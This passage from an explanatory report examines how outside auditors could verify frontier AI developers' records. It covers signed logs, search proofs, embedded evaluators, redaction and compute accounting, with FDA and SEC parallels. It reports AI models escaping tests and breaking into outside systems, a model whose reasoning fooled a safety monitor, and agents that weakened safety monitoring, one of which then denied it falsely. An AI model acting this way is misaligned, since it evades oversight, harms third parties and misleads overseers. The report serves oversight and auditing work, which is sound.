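Even perfect records for Model K don't rule out a Model L that the company never logged, nor do they show whether a better tester could have got checkpoint A to solve more than 38 tasks. Brundage and colleagues include cryptographic records of training at AAL-3 and tamper-evident logs at AAL-4, alongside many other measures. Auditors at the higher levels would also account for the company's computing power, to look for large undeclared training runs. AAL-4 would also include rewards for whistleblowers who reported hidden computing.

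If a developer adopted signed records but gave its auditor only three weeks of remote access, the audit would therefore still be AAL-1, though more reliable. Signed records would probably help most in practice at AAL-2, where auditors could spend less time working out which version was which and more time questioning staff and testing models.

The scale in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) would put more pressure on developers to open their records. It rates each stage of a system's lifecycle from 1 to 4, and the lowest stage rating becomes the overall rating. A stage gets a 1 if the auditor has inadequate access to it, so a developer that showed its auditor everything except the training data would get a 1 overall, however good its evaluations were.

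### Audits since January 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year with some investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the time, they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027.

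Auditors have since gained deeper access, but there is no known public example of an AAL-3 audit. METR's pilot with four developers, from 16 February to 16 March, assessed whole companies instead of single models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. But METR acknowledges that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Companies could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The pilot was close to AAL-2 in breadth, but its one-month length was shorter than AAL-2 requires.

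Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with close to an employee's access, could go further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company.

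The investigators at OpenAI couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Signed logs with outside log heads could have helped them check that nobody had altered the evidence after the incident, but wouldn't have given them the access they lacked.

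The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Such an evaluation would last as long as an AAL-3 audit but might not cover as much. Their recommended minimum covers internal agent monitoring, restrictions on those agents and model alignment, while an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything.

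Working so closely with a company may also make evaluators less willing to criticise it. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk in the office and go to staff drinks on Fridays start to see the employees almost as friends. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for each company to host several evaluation organisations. Signed records would help those organisations check each other's work. If one left checkpoint B out of its report on Model K, another could find the missing checkpoint by running the same query on the same log.

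## How would an auditor search the records?

For the Model K queries, the auditor had the whole log in a database. In most audits, the developer would hold the log, and the auditor would have to send queries and rely on the developer's software to answer them. A good search interface would let the auditor check the answers without trusting that software, and let the developer keep unrelated information secret. No frontier developer is publicly known to offer such an interface, although signatures, Merkle trees and witnesses provide most of the parts needed to build it.

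### A search in six steps

| Step | What happens | Model K example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The auditor and the developer sign a statement of which models, systems and dates the search covers | Model K and every model made from it, on all company systems, up to 30 April 2026 |
| 2. Query | The auditor submits a query, and the interface stores its exact text | All saved checkpoints |
| 3. Results | The interface returns each matching record with its position in the log and an inclusion proof | E3 at position 3 and E6 at position 6 |
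| 4. Check | The auditor gets a log head from a witness and checks the proofs against it | The head after E8, from the regulator |
| 5. Export | The interface puts the query, results, proofs, log head and public keys in one signed file | A file that a second auditor can check offline |
| 6. Access log | The interface records the search in a separate tamper-evident log | Who searched, when, the query and the number of results |

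A badly chosen scope can make all the later steps useless. Defining the scope by descent is safer than defining it by model name, because each new checkpoint's record includes the hash of its parent checkpoint. The scope statement should also list any systems the developer excluded, so that readers of the audit report know about them.

The head in step 4 has to come from outside the company, which could otherwise build a separate log for the audit. The head also includes the number of records, so an auditor who receives two results knows that the log contains eight records.

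The access log protects both sides. If a confidential test set leaks, the company can see who opened it, and a regulator can see how thoroughly the auditor searched. But a company that watches the queries as they arrive also learns what the auditor suspects. If the auditor asks for every record about checkpoint B, for example, the company could prepare its staff before the auditor interviews them. To prevent this, the auditor could keep the access log until the report is finished and give the company only the log heads before then. The company could later use those log heads to check that nobody had removed a search.

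### Why a proof for each result is not enough

Suppose the auditor asks for all saved checkpoints and the developer returns only E3. The inclusion proof shows that E3 is in the log, but it does not show whether the log contains other saved checkpoints. The auditor would wrongly conclude that checkpoint A was the only one and would not learn about the fine-tuning in E6.

The simplest remedy is a full scan. The auditor takes all eight records, recalculates the root, compares it with the head from the witness, and runs the query on their own computer. The developer can't leave out a record without changing the root. A million lifecycle records of 2 kilobytes each take up 2 gigabytes, which a laptop can hash in well under a minute. The drawback is that the auditor has to receive every record, including those about unreleased models.

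A committed sorted index avoids this. The developer sorts the records by the fields that auditors search most, builds a second Merkle tree over the sorted list, and includes its root in the signed log head. Sorted by event type and then by weights hash, Model K's index looks like this:

| Position | Event type | Weights | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval | 7c1e… | E5 |
| 2 | Checkpoint saved | 7c1e… | E3 |
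| 3 | Checkpoint saved | f35a… | E6 |
| 4 | Dataset registered | None | E1 |
| 5 | Deployment completed | f35a… | E7 |
| 6 | Evaluation | 7c1e… | E4 |
| 7 | Incident opened | None | E8 |
| 8 | Training started | None | E2 |

When the auditor asks for all saved checkpoints, the developer has to return positions 2 and 3 and the entries on either side. Positions 1 and 4 have different event types, so a correctly sorted list can't contain another saved checkpoint. If the developer left out E6, the auditor would notice that position 3 was missing.

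The developer can also use the index to prove that a record does not exist. An evaluation of checkpoint B would come directly after the evaluation of checkpoint A, because f35a… sorts after 7c1e…. The developer can show that position 6 is the evaluation of A and position 7 is the incident. From these two entries, the auditor can tell that the log contains no evaluation of B without reading the other records.

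The index is the weak point, because a dishonest developer could leave out E6, or list it as "Maintenance", before signing the head. Witnesses wouldn't notice, because they check that a log only grows at the end, and new index entries can go anywhere in the list. Someone with access to every record therefore has to rebuild the index and confirm its root. An embedded evaluator could do this for each published head, and other auditors could then rely on the evaluator's signature. Spot checks would probably miss a single false entry in a large index.

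Neither method would find an evaluation of B that an engineer had logged as a "trial run".

### Showing part of a record

E4 contains facts that most auditors need, such as the checkpoint's hash, and others that the evaluator may want to protect, such as which biological weapons test it used. If the evaluator signed the record as one block of text, nobody could check the signature on a copy with parts hidden. Instead, the evaluator can hash each field with its own long random value, called a salt, and sign the list of hashes. To reveal a field, the developer gives the auditor the field's value and salt. The auditor hashes the two together and compares the result with the signed list.

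| Field in E4 | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 9 March 2026, 16:20 UTC, and its salt |
| Event type | Evaluation, and its salt |
| Model | Model K, checkpoint A, 7c1e…, and its salt |
| Dataset | Hash only |
| Score | Hash only |

Each field needs its own salt. If the fields shared one, an auditor who received it along with the timestamp could also work out the score. A test of 200 tasks has only 201 possible scores, so the auditor could hash each one with the salt and find the match.

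This method lets the auditor see every omission, including that E4 has a score the developer is hiding. The developer can also reveal the score years later and prove that it is the original. But the developer chooses which fields to open, and could reveal only the flattering ones. The contract should therefore list the fields that must always be open. For Model K these would include at least the event type, time, weights hash and signer, because the auditor needs them to use the sorted index.

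For longer material, such as E4's results file, the developer can provide a signed pointer and let the auditor read the file on site. The auditor should calculate the file's hash with software that the developer doesn't control, because otherwise the developer could display an edited file along with the expected hash. Reading on site is slow, but the auditor can follow an unexpected lead and ask an engineer about it the same day.

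The auditor could also send a search program into a chip's trusted execution environment. The program would read every record, recalculate the root, run the query and release only the answer. Its signed statement would include the program's hash, the log head and the result. The auditor would get the result of a full scan without seeing the records, but would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

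The developer would have to review the queries, because even short answers can leak secrets. An auditor could ask whether the score in E4 was above 100, then keep halving the range, and find any score from 0 to 200 in at most eight questions. Limiting the number of questions about each record would help, but it would also hinder auditors with good reasons to ask more.

### Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts

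A lifecycle log is small compared with a developer's transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did in each session. After an incident such as E8, an auditor would want to search the transcripts as well as the log.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, using AI agents to speed up the search. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and scanning them revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The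 mistake seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to scan.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

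Finding all four again suggests that the method works for incidents of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds because staff already knew about these four when they designed the search. An AI reviewer can also be misled by what it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the incident Anthropic considered most concerning. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor too. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on.

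An auditor could test the initial scan by reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts it did not flag. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 and finds no incidents. If a fraction p of the unflagged transcripts contained incidents, the probability of finding none would be:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The chance of finding nothing in the sample falls to 5% when the rate, p, is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, or about 470,000 of the 472 million transcripts. That is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To bring the limit down to 100 transcripts, the auditor would have to read about 14 million and find nothing.

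The auditor could instead have an AI model read everything. METR has published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of AI, and the access it requested in October 2026 reportedly includes about 400 million input tokens a minute. If the average transcript has 10,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, the calculation is:

481 million × 10,000 = 4.81 trillion tokens

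4.81 trillion ÷ 400 million a minute = 12,025 minutes, or about eight days

Reading only the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take less than four hours. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the full scan would cost about $4.8 million, several times the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the starting price of an AAL-2 audit. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so their transcripts were probably far longer than 10,000 tokens. If transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens, the full scan would take 84 days.

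An auditor could sensibly combine the two methods by reading high-risk groups of transcripts in full and sampling the rest. All four incidents, for example, came from security tests built by the same outside partner. If those tests had produced 100,000 transcripts of average length, a model could read them all in two and a half minutes at METR's reported rate.

Searching for flagged exchanges is faster than reading transcripts, but it works only if the system that flags them was on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal-only setting that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones. Until April 2026, the setting affected about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 people on platforms for collecting human feedback. An auditor who searched those exchanges for flags would have found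 none, and would have had to read the raw transcripts to find any dangerous requests. A search interface should therefore show which filters and loggers were running during the period searched, along with the number of results.

### The terms of the 2026 evaluations

How much an auditor can search depends mainly on its agreement with the developer. In its pilot with four developers, reported in May 2026, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public report.

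METR later worked more closely with Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

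One METR review of Anthropic from this period, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), lacked such access. It drew only on the company's internal risk report and was done under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication.

Six evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project to review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

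| Evaluation | Access | Duration | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four developers | Internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information | 16 February to 16 March | Companies could redact their own non-public information and withdraw silently, but could not veto the public report |
| METR, AI research at Anthropic | Internal data, about 15 staff interviews and the private risk report | 12 August to 29 October | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it |
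| Jurkovic and colleagues, misalignment at Anthropic | The internal risk report only | A relatively light review, published 20 October | Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication, and did neither |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Agreed areas of training, evaluation and internal deployment | Four months | Apollo plans public reports and may explain its conditions and limits |
| Transluce, OpenAI | On-site review of internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks | Transluce plans to report to OpenAI and the public |

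METR also has an eight-week agreement, which can be extended, to investigate Anthropic's four security incidents. According to Anthropic, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This should help with the first scan's problem, since METR can look beyond the material Anthropic thought relevant.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes METR's new access as "employee-like" and promises that METR will publish its results. OpenAI's arrangements seem narrower. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo, Goodfire and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee.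 OpenAI says the agreements fulfil a different commitment, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz accepts that this may be true.

By 4 December, Apollo had publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its limits publicly. Without that right, readers might later have taken an inconclusive report as mild reassurance.

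Restricting evaluators to finished models would be a more serious limit. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. By that reasoning, Model K's auditor would need access before E5, while there was still time to delay the release.

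### Disputes over redaction

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. As Bot Mutiny reports, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

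This concern is reasonable and only partly commercial. If the evidence showed which methods had sped up Anthropic's research, publishing it could help competitors build dangerous models sooner. Anthropic also argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that one way to avoid this is to let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions instead.

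That arrangement works best when the evidence is easy to interpret, and here it was not. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. Cotra (2026) objects more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. In Cotra's view, the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditors to just verify companies' claims, because companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify.

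Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer by proposing that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly report whether they could verify or falsify them. An auditor with a good search interface could test a claim such as "no evaluation run in 2026 reached the open internet". A claim that a model would never try to undermine its developer is much harder to test, and Cotra's objection still holds for such claims.

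A company's summary of its evidence can also give a different impression from the evidence itself. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording left out how close the estimate was to two, though it wasn't false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of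 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The newer terms at least make redactions more visible. In the pilot with four developers, METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note. For the later assessment of Anthropic's research, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were still hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to hide.

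### Which of these problems signed records would ease

Signed records would help most with finding missing material. If Anthropic had kept a signed record of every evaluation run, naming the partner that built the test, staff could have listed all of that partner's runs in one query and would have found the January run. A query for runs with internet access might still have missed it, because the tests connected to the internet through a configuration error and a record of the intended settings would have shown no access. An auditor should therefore search by facts that don't depend on the system having worked as planned, such as who built the test and when it ran.

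Signed records would make samples more trustworthy. If the developer committed to the hashes of all 481 million transcripts in a log head before the auditor chose 3,000 at random, staff couldn't secretly replace an embarrassing one. The auditor would still need eight days to read the sample, and the statistics would be the same.

METR's table of evidence could have included a signed, salted hash of each document that Anthropic withheld. A second evaluator with access could then confirm that it was reading the same documents. If Anthropic released them in 2029, when they might no longer help competitors, readers could check that nobody had revised them. But the hashes would not give the public any of the evidence now or show whether a redaction was justified.

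The terms of an evaluation could also be a signed record. If OpenAI and Apollo had registered the agreed scope with an outside log in November, anyone could have compared it with the scope in December. METR's pilot allowed companies to withdraw silently partway through an evaluation. Registering the start of every evaluation would expose such withdrawals. A company that wants to be able to withdraw silently would probably refuse to register, so a regulator might have to require registration.

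Better records would do little to reduce an evaluator's dependence on the company. METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with developers, and that it therefore had a relatively high bar for challenging redactions in the pilot. Such an evaluator could find a signed, complete and damaging record and still hesitate to push hard for its publication.

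## What can be missing when every signature is valid?

Log heads and witnesses can expose later changes to a trail, but not an event that nobody logged or an entry that was wrong from the start, because there is no earlier version to compare the trail with.

| Failure | Model K example |
|---|---|
| An event that nobody logged | On 27 March an engineer tests checkpoint B, which solves 71 of the 200 biological weapons tasks. The company's limit is 60, and the engineer logs nothing. |
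| An entry that was false when written | E4 says the safety filters were off. They were on, so the score of 38 is too low. |
| An entry written late | On 22 April, the day after staff noticed the incident, the risk officer writes an approval of checkpoint B and dates it 1 April. |
| Work on another system | A team fine-tunes checkpoint A on rented machines that have no logging tools, and brings back only the finished weights. |
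| A favourable selection of runs | The evaluator runs the test five times, gets scores from 38 to 66, and logs only the 38. |
| Collusion among signers | The evaluator and the risk officer agree before the test that checkpoint A will pass. Each signs with a separate key. |

An outside timestamp would reveal the backdated approval but would not help in the other five cases. Most of these failures can also happen without any intent to deceive, and the signatures look the same either way. An engineer may forget to log a test, and an evaluator who discards four high scores may sincerely believe the server was faulty.

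### Messages outside the archive

US law requires securities firms to keep their staff's business messages so that investigators can find out who said what. The firms archived their approved channels, but many employees did business by text and WhatsApp on their own phones.

The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2021), fined JPMorgan $75 million for keeping none of the messages that employees sent through unapproved channels. Employees had used these channels since at least July 2015, against bank policy, and so had some of the supervisors who were supposed to enforce it. Investigators had demanded certain communications from JPMorgan, but they learned about these messages only because a third party handed over its copies. The bank then told them it already knew the practice was widespread.

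The main securities regulator, the SEC (2022), then charged 16 firms, which agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion. The firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of bankers and traders, and all 16 found the problem. By November 2024 the SEC (2024) had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties.

The regulator's present leadership thinks these cases were a mistake. The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, and says the cases identified no direct harm to investors and misallocated its resources. This criticism concerns the punishment, since the firms had admitted that the records were missing. Harm is also hard to identify when the messages that might show it weren't kept, and the 2022 announcement said that the gaps had probably deprived investigators of evidence in various cases. Still, the criticism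 is a fair warning to AI regulators, who could spend years penalising companies for not keeping chat messages that don't matter to safety.

Protecting an audit trail does not capture messages sent outside it. JPMorgan could have signed and hashed every message in its archive, and this would not have preserved any more WhatsApp messages. Similarly, if Model K's risk officer and product director discussed checkpoint B's score of 71 on their own phones, the company's trail would not include that discussion.

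### Tests outside the audit trail

Drug laboratories are a closer parallel, because they test products before release and have a financial interest in the result. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, sets requirements for electronic records and signatures, including audit trails. The FDA's manufacturing rules also require laboratories to keep complete data from all their tests. In its guide to these rules, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the FDA prohibits "testing into compliance", which means retesting until a sample passes.

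The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026) describes how this happened at Ava Inc., a drug maker in Illinois. Analysts made "trial injections", putting a sample of the product into a measuring instrument before the official test. In one case the trial result was above the permitted range. The analyst made a second trial injection, then repeated the test, got a passing result and reported only that one. Nobody reported or investigated the failures. Inspectors also found deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin.

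Ava blamed an operator for breaking company procedure. But one of Ava's written procedures required a trial injection and said the result was for information only and did not belong in the raw data. Staff who followed it would have produced an incomplete record every time. An AI developer could make the same mistake by deciding that "trial runs" of a safety test don't count as evaluations.

The audit trail for another of Ava's instruments showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, but a separate usage log showed that staff had tested drugs on it that week. An analyst said the system often crashed, so a fault may have caused the gap. Either way, someone who read only the audit trail would have concluded that the instrument was idle.

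Other laboratories kept an official record that differed from the original data. At Tentamus India, the FDA (2026) found two garbage bags of torn records, including original data from a study whose official file held only handwritten values. According to *FDA Warning Letter*, a trade article about the case, staff also wrote results in personal diaries, and the laboratory had pre-signed and backdated data. At Shiva Analyticals, the FDA (2025) found discarded scale printouts whose weights differed from those in the test records.

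Warning letters show that these failures happened despite audit-trail rules, but not how common the failures are, since the letters cover only companies where inspectors found serious problems. The inspectors found the failures by searching bins, comparing logs and questioning analysts. They had a legal right to do so, but most AI auditors have only the access that a developer grants them.

### Checks that can reveal a gap

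To guard against missing records, the FDA suggests that laboratories issue blank forms in numbered sets and account for every form afterwards, including the spoiled ones. A developer could do the same with its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. The scheduler would give each job the next number before it starts, and the trail would have to record a result, a failure or a cancellation for every number. Suppose the scheduler issued numbers 4101 to 4106 for tests of Model K in March, and the trail has an outcome for every number except 4104. The auditor would then know which job to ask about. Numbering the log entries instead would not reveal the missing record, because an entry that nobody writes doesn't use up a number.

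Staff can also declare their plans before a run starts. For E4, the evaluator would register the checkpoint, the test, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing the final score. If the plan is five runs and the rule is to report the highest score, the evaluator can't later report the 38 instead. A determined team could still rehearse on another system and declare the run only once it expected to pass, much as Ava's analysts did with their trial injections.

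Billing records can expose a rehearsal. If each of the 200 tasks uses about 5,000 tokens, one run of the test uses about a million. If the server's billing system shows 5.1 million tokens for the evaluator's account on 9 March, the evaluator may have run the test five times, or the software may have retried many failed requests. The auditor can ask which. Bills are useful because the finance department keeps them for a different purpose, and a cloud provider or outside evaluator may hold its own copy. JPMorgan's missing messages similarly came to light through records held by the other people in the conversations.

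To detect a false entry, an auditor needs to compare it with the original data, so the developer should keep the raw answers behind E4 as well as the score. Implausible patterns can also suggest that an entry is false. At the testing company Mid-Link, the FDA (2024) noticed that several animals in the same study had supposedly gained exactly 0.5 grams between weighings, which it called improbable. An AI auditor might be equally suspicious if all 200 tasks had taken exactly 30 seconds. To check whether the filters were off, the evaluator could include a harmless phrase that they always block. If the model answers it normally, the filters were probably off.

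Unannounced visits make it harder to appear compliant just for the inspection. The FDA (2020) found that the Shriram Institute had switched on the audit trails of some instruments only around 11 October 2019, when the agency announced its inspection. Inspectors had found the same problem in 2016, and the institute had promised in writing to fix it. At a frontier developer, an embedded evaluator could check at random times whether the jobs running match the records arriving in the log.

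Collusion is the hardest failure to detect, because the people who should contradict a false record have agreed to support it. Interviews and whistleblowers offer the best chance of detecting it. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective and note that both can test a wide range of claims, including those about development practices. An auditor could interview the evaluator and the risk officer separately about how they settled E4, then speak to the junior staff who ran the test.

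Whistleblowing needs money, protection and people to read the reports. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, and awarded about $60 million to 48 whistleblowers. The number of tips is a poor measure of their value. The year before, two people sent over 14,000 of the more than 24,000 whistleblower tips the SEC received. Regulators can also reward companies for disclosing their own gaps. In the SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024), the three firms that reported themselves paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million, while the largest penalties were $50 million. The firms differed in size, so the gap overstates the discount, but the SEC confirmed that self-reporting significantly lowered the three penalties.

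### Accounting for every chip-hour

Large training runs are difficult to hide completely because they occupy so many chips. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre registers what its chips did, lets a verifier check the register, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

Suppose Model K's developer has 10,000 chips and the auditor examines a month of 720 hours. The lifecycle records account for 6.6 million chip-hours.

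10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million chip-hours available

7.2 million − 6.6 million = 0.6 million chip-hours unexplained

The gap is 8.3% of the total, equivalent to 833 chips running all month. To convert it into computation, the auditor needs a speed for each chip. A reasonable assumption is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical peak of an NVIDIA H100 at a common training precision:

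600,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The gap could therefore hide the training of a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of the largest Llama 2 model Meta released in 2023. This is well below a current frontier run, but twelve months with the same gap would add up to about 10²⁵ operations, so the auditor should keep a running total. Newer chips could do more than twice as much computation in the same hours.

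The auditor should rule out innocent causes before suspecting a secret run. Evidence from outside the lifecycle log should support each explanation, as in this hypothetical breakdown.

| Explanation | Evidence | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 300 chips were out of service all month | Repair tickets, supplier's delivery notes | 216,000 |
| Chips stood idle between jobs | Power readings | 252,000 |
| Jobs crashed before writing a final record | Scheduler's start records, error files | 96,000 |
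| No explanation yet | None | 36,000 |

The two systems may also count differently. One might record all the hours a team reserved chips, and the other only the hours the chips were busy. Chips that serve customers may have their own log, and a job that runs past midnight on the last day may fall into the wrong month. If 36,000 chip-hours are still unexplained after these checks, they could account for about 5 × 10²² operations, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens.

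The logged hours need checking too. A developer could hide a run by booking 1.2 million chip-hours to a job that needed only 0.7 million, and the totals would still match. An auditor can compare the hours with the size of the declared job, or re-run a sample of it. The number of chips may also be wrong, for example if the developer rented another 2,000 from a cloud company and left them out. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres and count the chips, and they warn that even fairly small sites may need monitoring, since a covert run could spread across several of them. A national regulator could also ask cloud companies for their invoices.

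Compute accounting is much less effective at detecting the omissions that matter most in Model K. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 417 chip-hours at the assumed speed. That is 0.006% of the month's total, far smaller than any realistic margin of error. A safety test usually takes even less compute. An auditor could therefore use the method to look for an undeclared pretraining run, but would need job numbers, bills and interviews to find the fine-tuning behind checkpoint B or an unlogged test of it.

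### Records that AI agents write

AI agents can write the code for a job, run it and then write the record of what happened. A fluent record can make it look as though someone did the work. The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) concerns Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. The company had not validated its manufacturing process before selling its products, and said the agent had never mentioned the requirement. The FDA replied that an authorised person in the company's quality unit must review and clear anything an agent produces for these purposes.

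Purolea was a badly run company, where the inspector also found insects and filth, so the case is weak evidence of how a frontier developer would use agents. The FDA's remedy would also be hard to apply at a frontier developer's scale. If agents wrote 400 records a day and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, one day's records would take about 33 hours to review. Reviewers would start approving records without reading them, or the company would assign the review to another agent.

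A second agent is a weaker check than a second person, especially if both agents run on the same model. Suppose one agent fine-tunes checkpoint A, another writes entry E6 and a third reviews it. Each has its own key, so the trail appears to have three independent signers. But if all three run on the same model, and that model tends to misread a certain kind of error message, they may all make the same mistake without colluding. Agents' records should therefore name the underlying model, so that an auditor can see how independent the signers were.

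An agent may also give a false account of its actions. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases, and that one of them then falsely denied it. An auditor shouldn't treat an agent's description of its work as proof of what it did. The scheduler can record which job ran, and the storage system can record which files changed. The agent's explanation can go in a separate field, labelled as its own account. People can then review a random sample, along with every case in which the agent's account conflicts with the other records.

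### Keeping the recorder separate

A training job, an AI agent or a team of engineers should not control the system that records its work. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA recommends giving administrator rights to people independent of those responsible for the records' content. At Ava, the analysts who tested the drugs had administrator rights and could change or delete data. At Adamson Analytical Laboratories, the FDA (2021) found that analysts could switch audit trails on and off, and that instruments had run without an active trail from at least April 2018 until February 2021.

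For Model K, the recorder should run on separate machines managed by a separate team. Engineers and agents could send it new entries but could not edit old ones, change its settings or turn it off. The scheduler and storage system would send it entries directly, so recording E6 would not depend on someone in the fine-tuning team remembering to do it. Any change to the recorder's code would need approval from someone outside the teams it records. Hardware attestation could help confirm that the approved code was running.

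The recorder should also make its own failures visible. It could sign a short "heartbeat" record every minute, even when nothing else happens. A working recorder would have produced 11,520 heartbeats over the eight days when Ava's audit trail was blank, so anyone reading the trail could have told whether the recorder had failed or there was nothing else to record.

A strict version of this design would stop all jobs whenever the recorder failed. That would prevent unrecorded work, but a one-hour fault would waste 10,000 chip-hours at Model K's developer, and engineers would soon press for a way to override the shutdown. A less wasteful compromise is to let running jobs continue while storing their records locally, block new jobs, and alert the compliance officer.

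Separate teams can still report to the same executive, who could order one team to deploy checkpoint B and the other to pause the recorder. The heartbeats should therefore also go to an auditor or regulator, who would notice within minutes if they stopped and could ask why before the people involved had time to agree on an explanation.

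## What do the laws require, and how could regulators use signed records?

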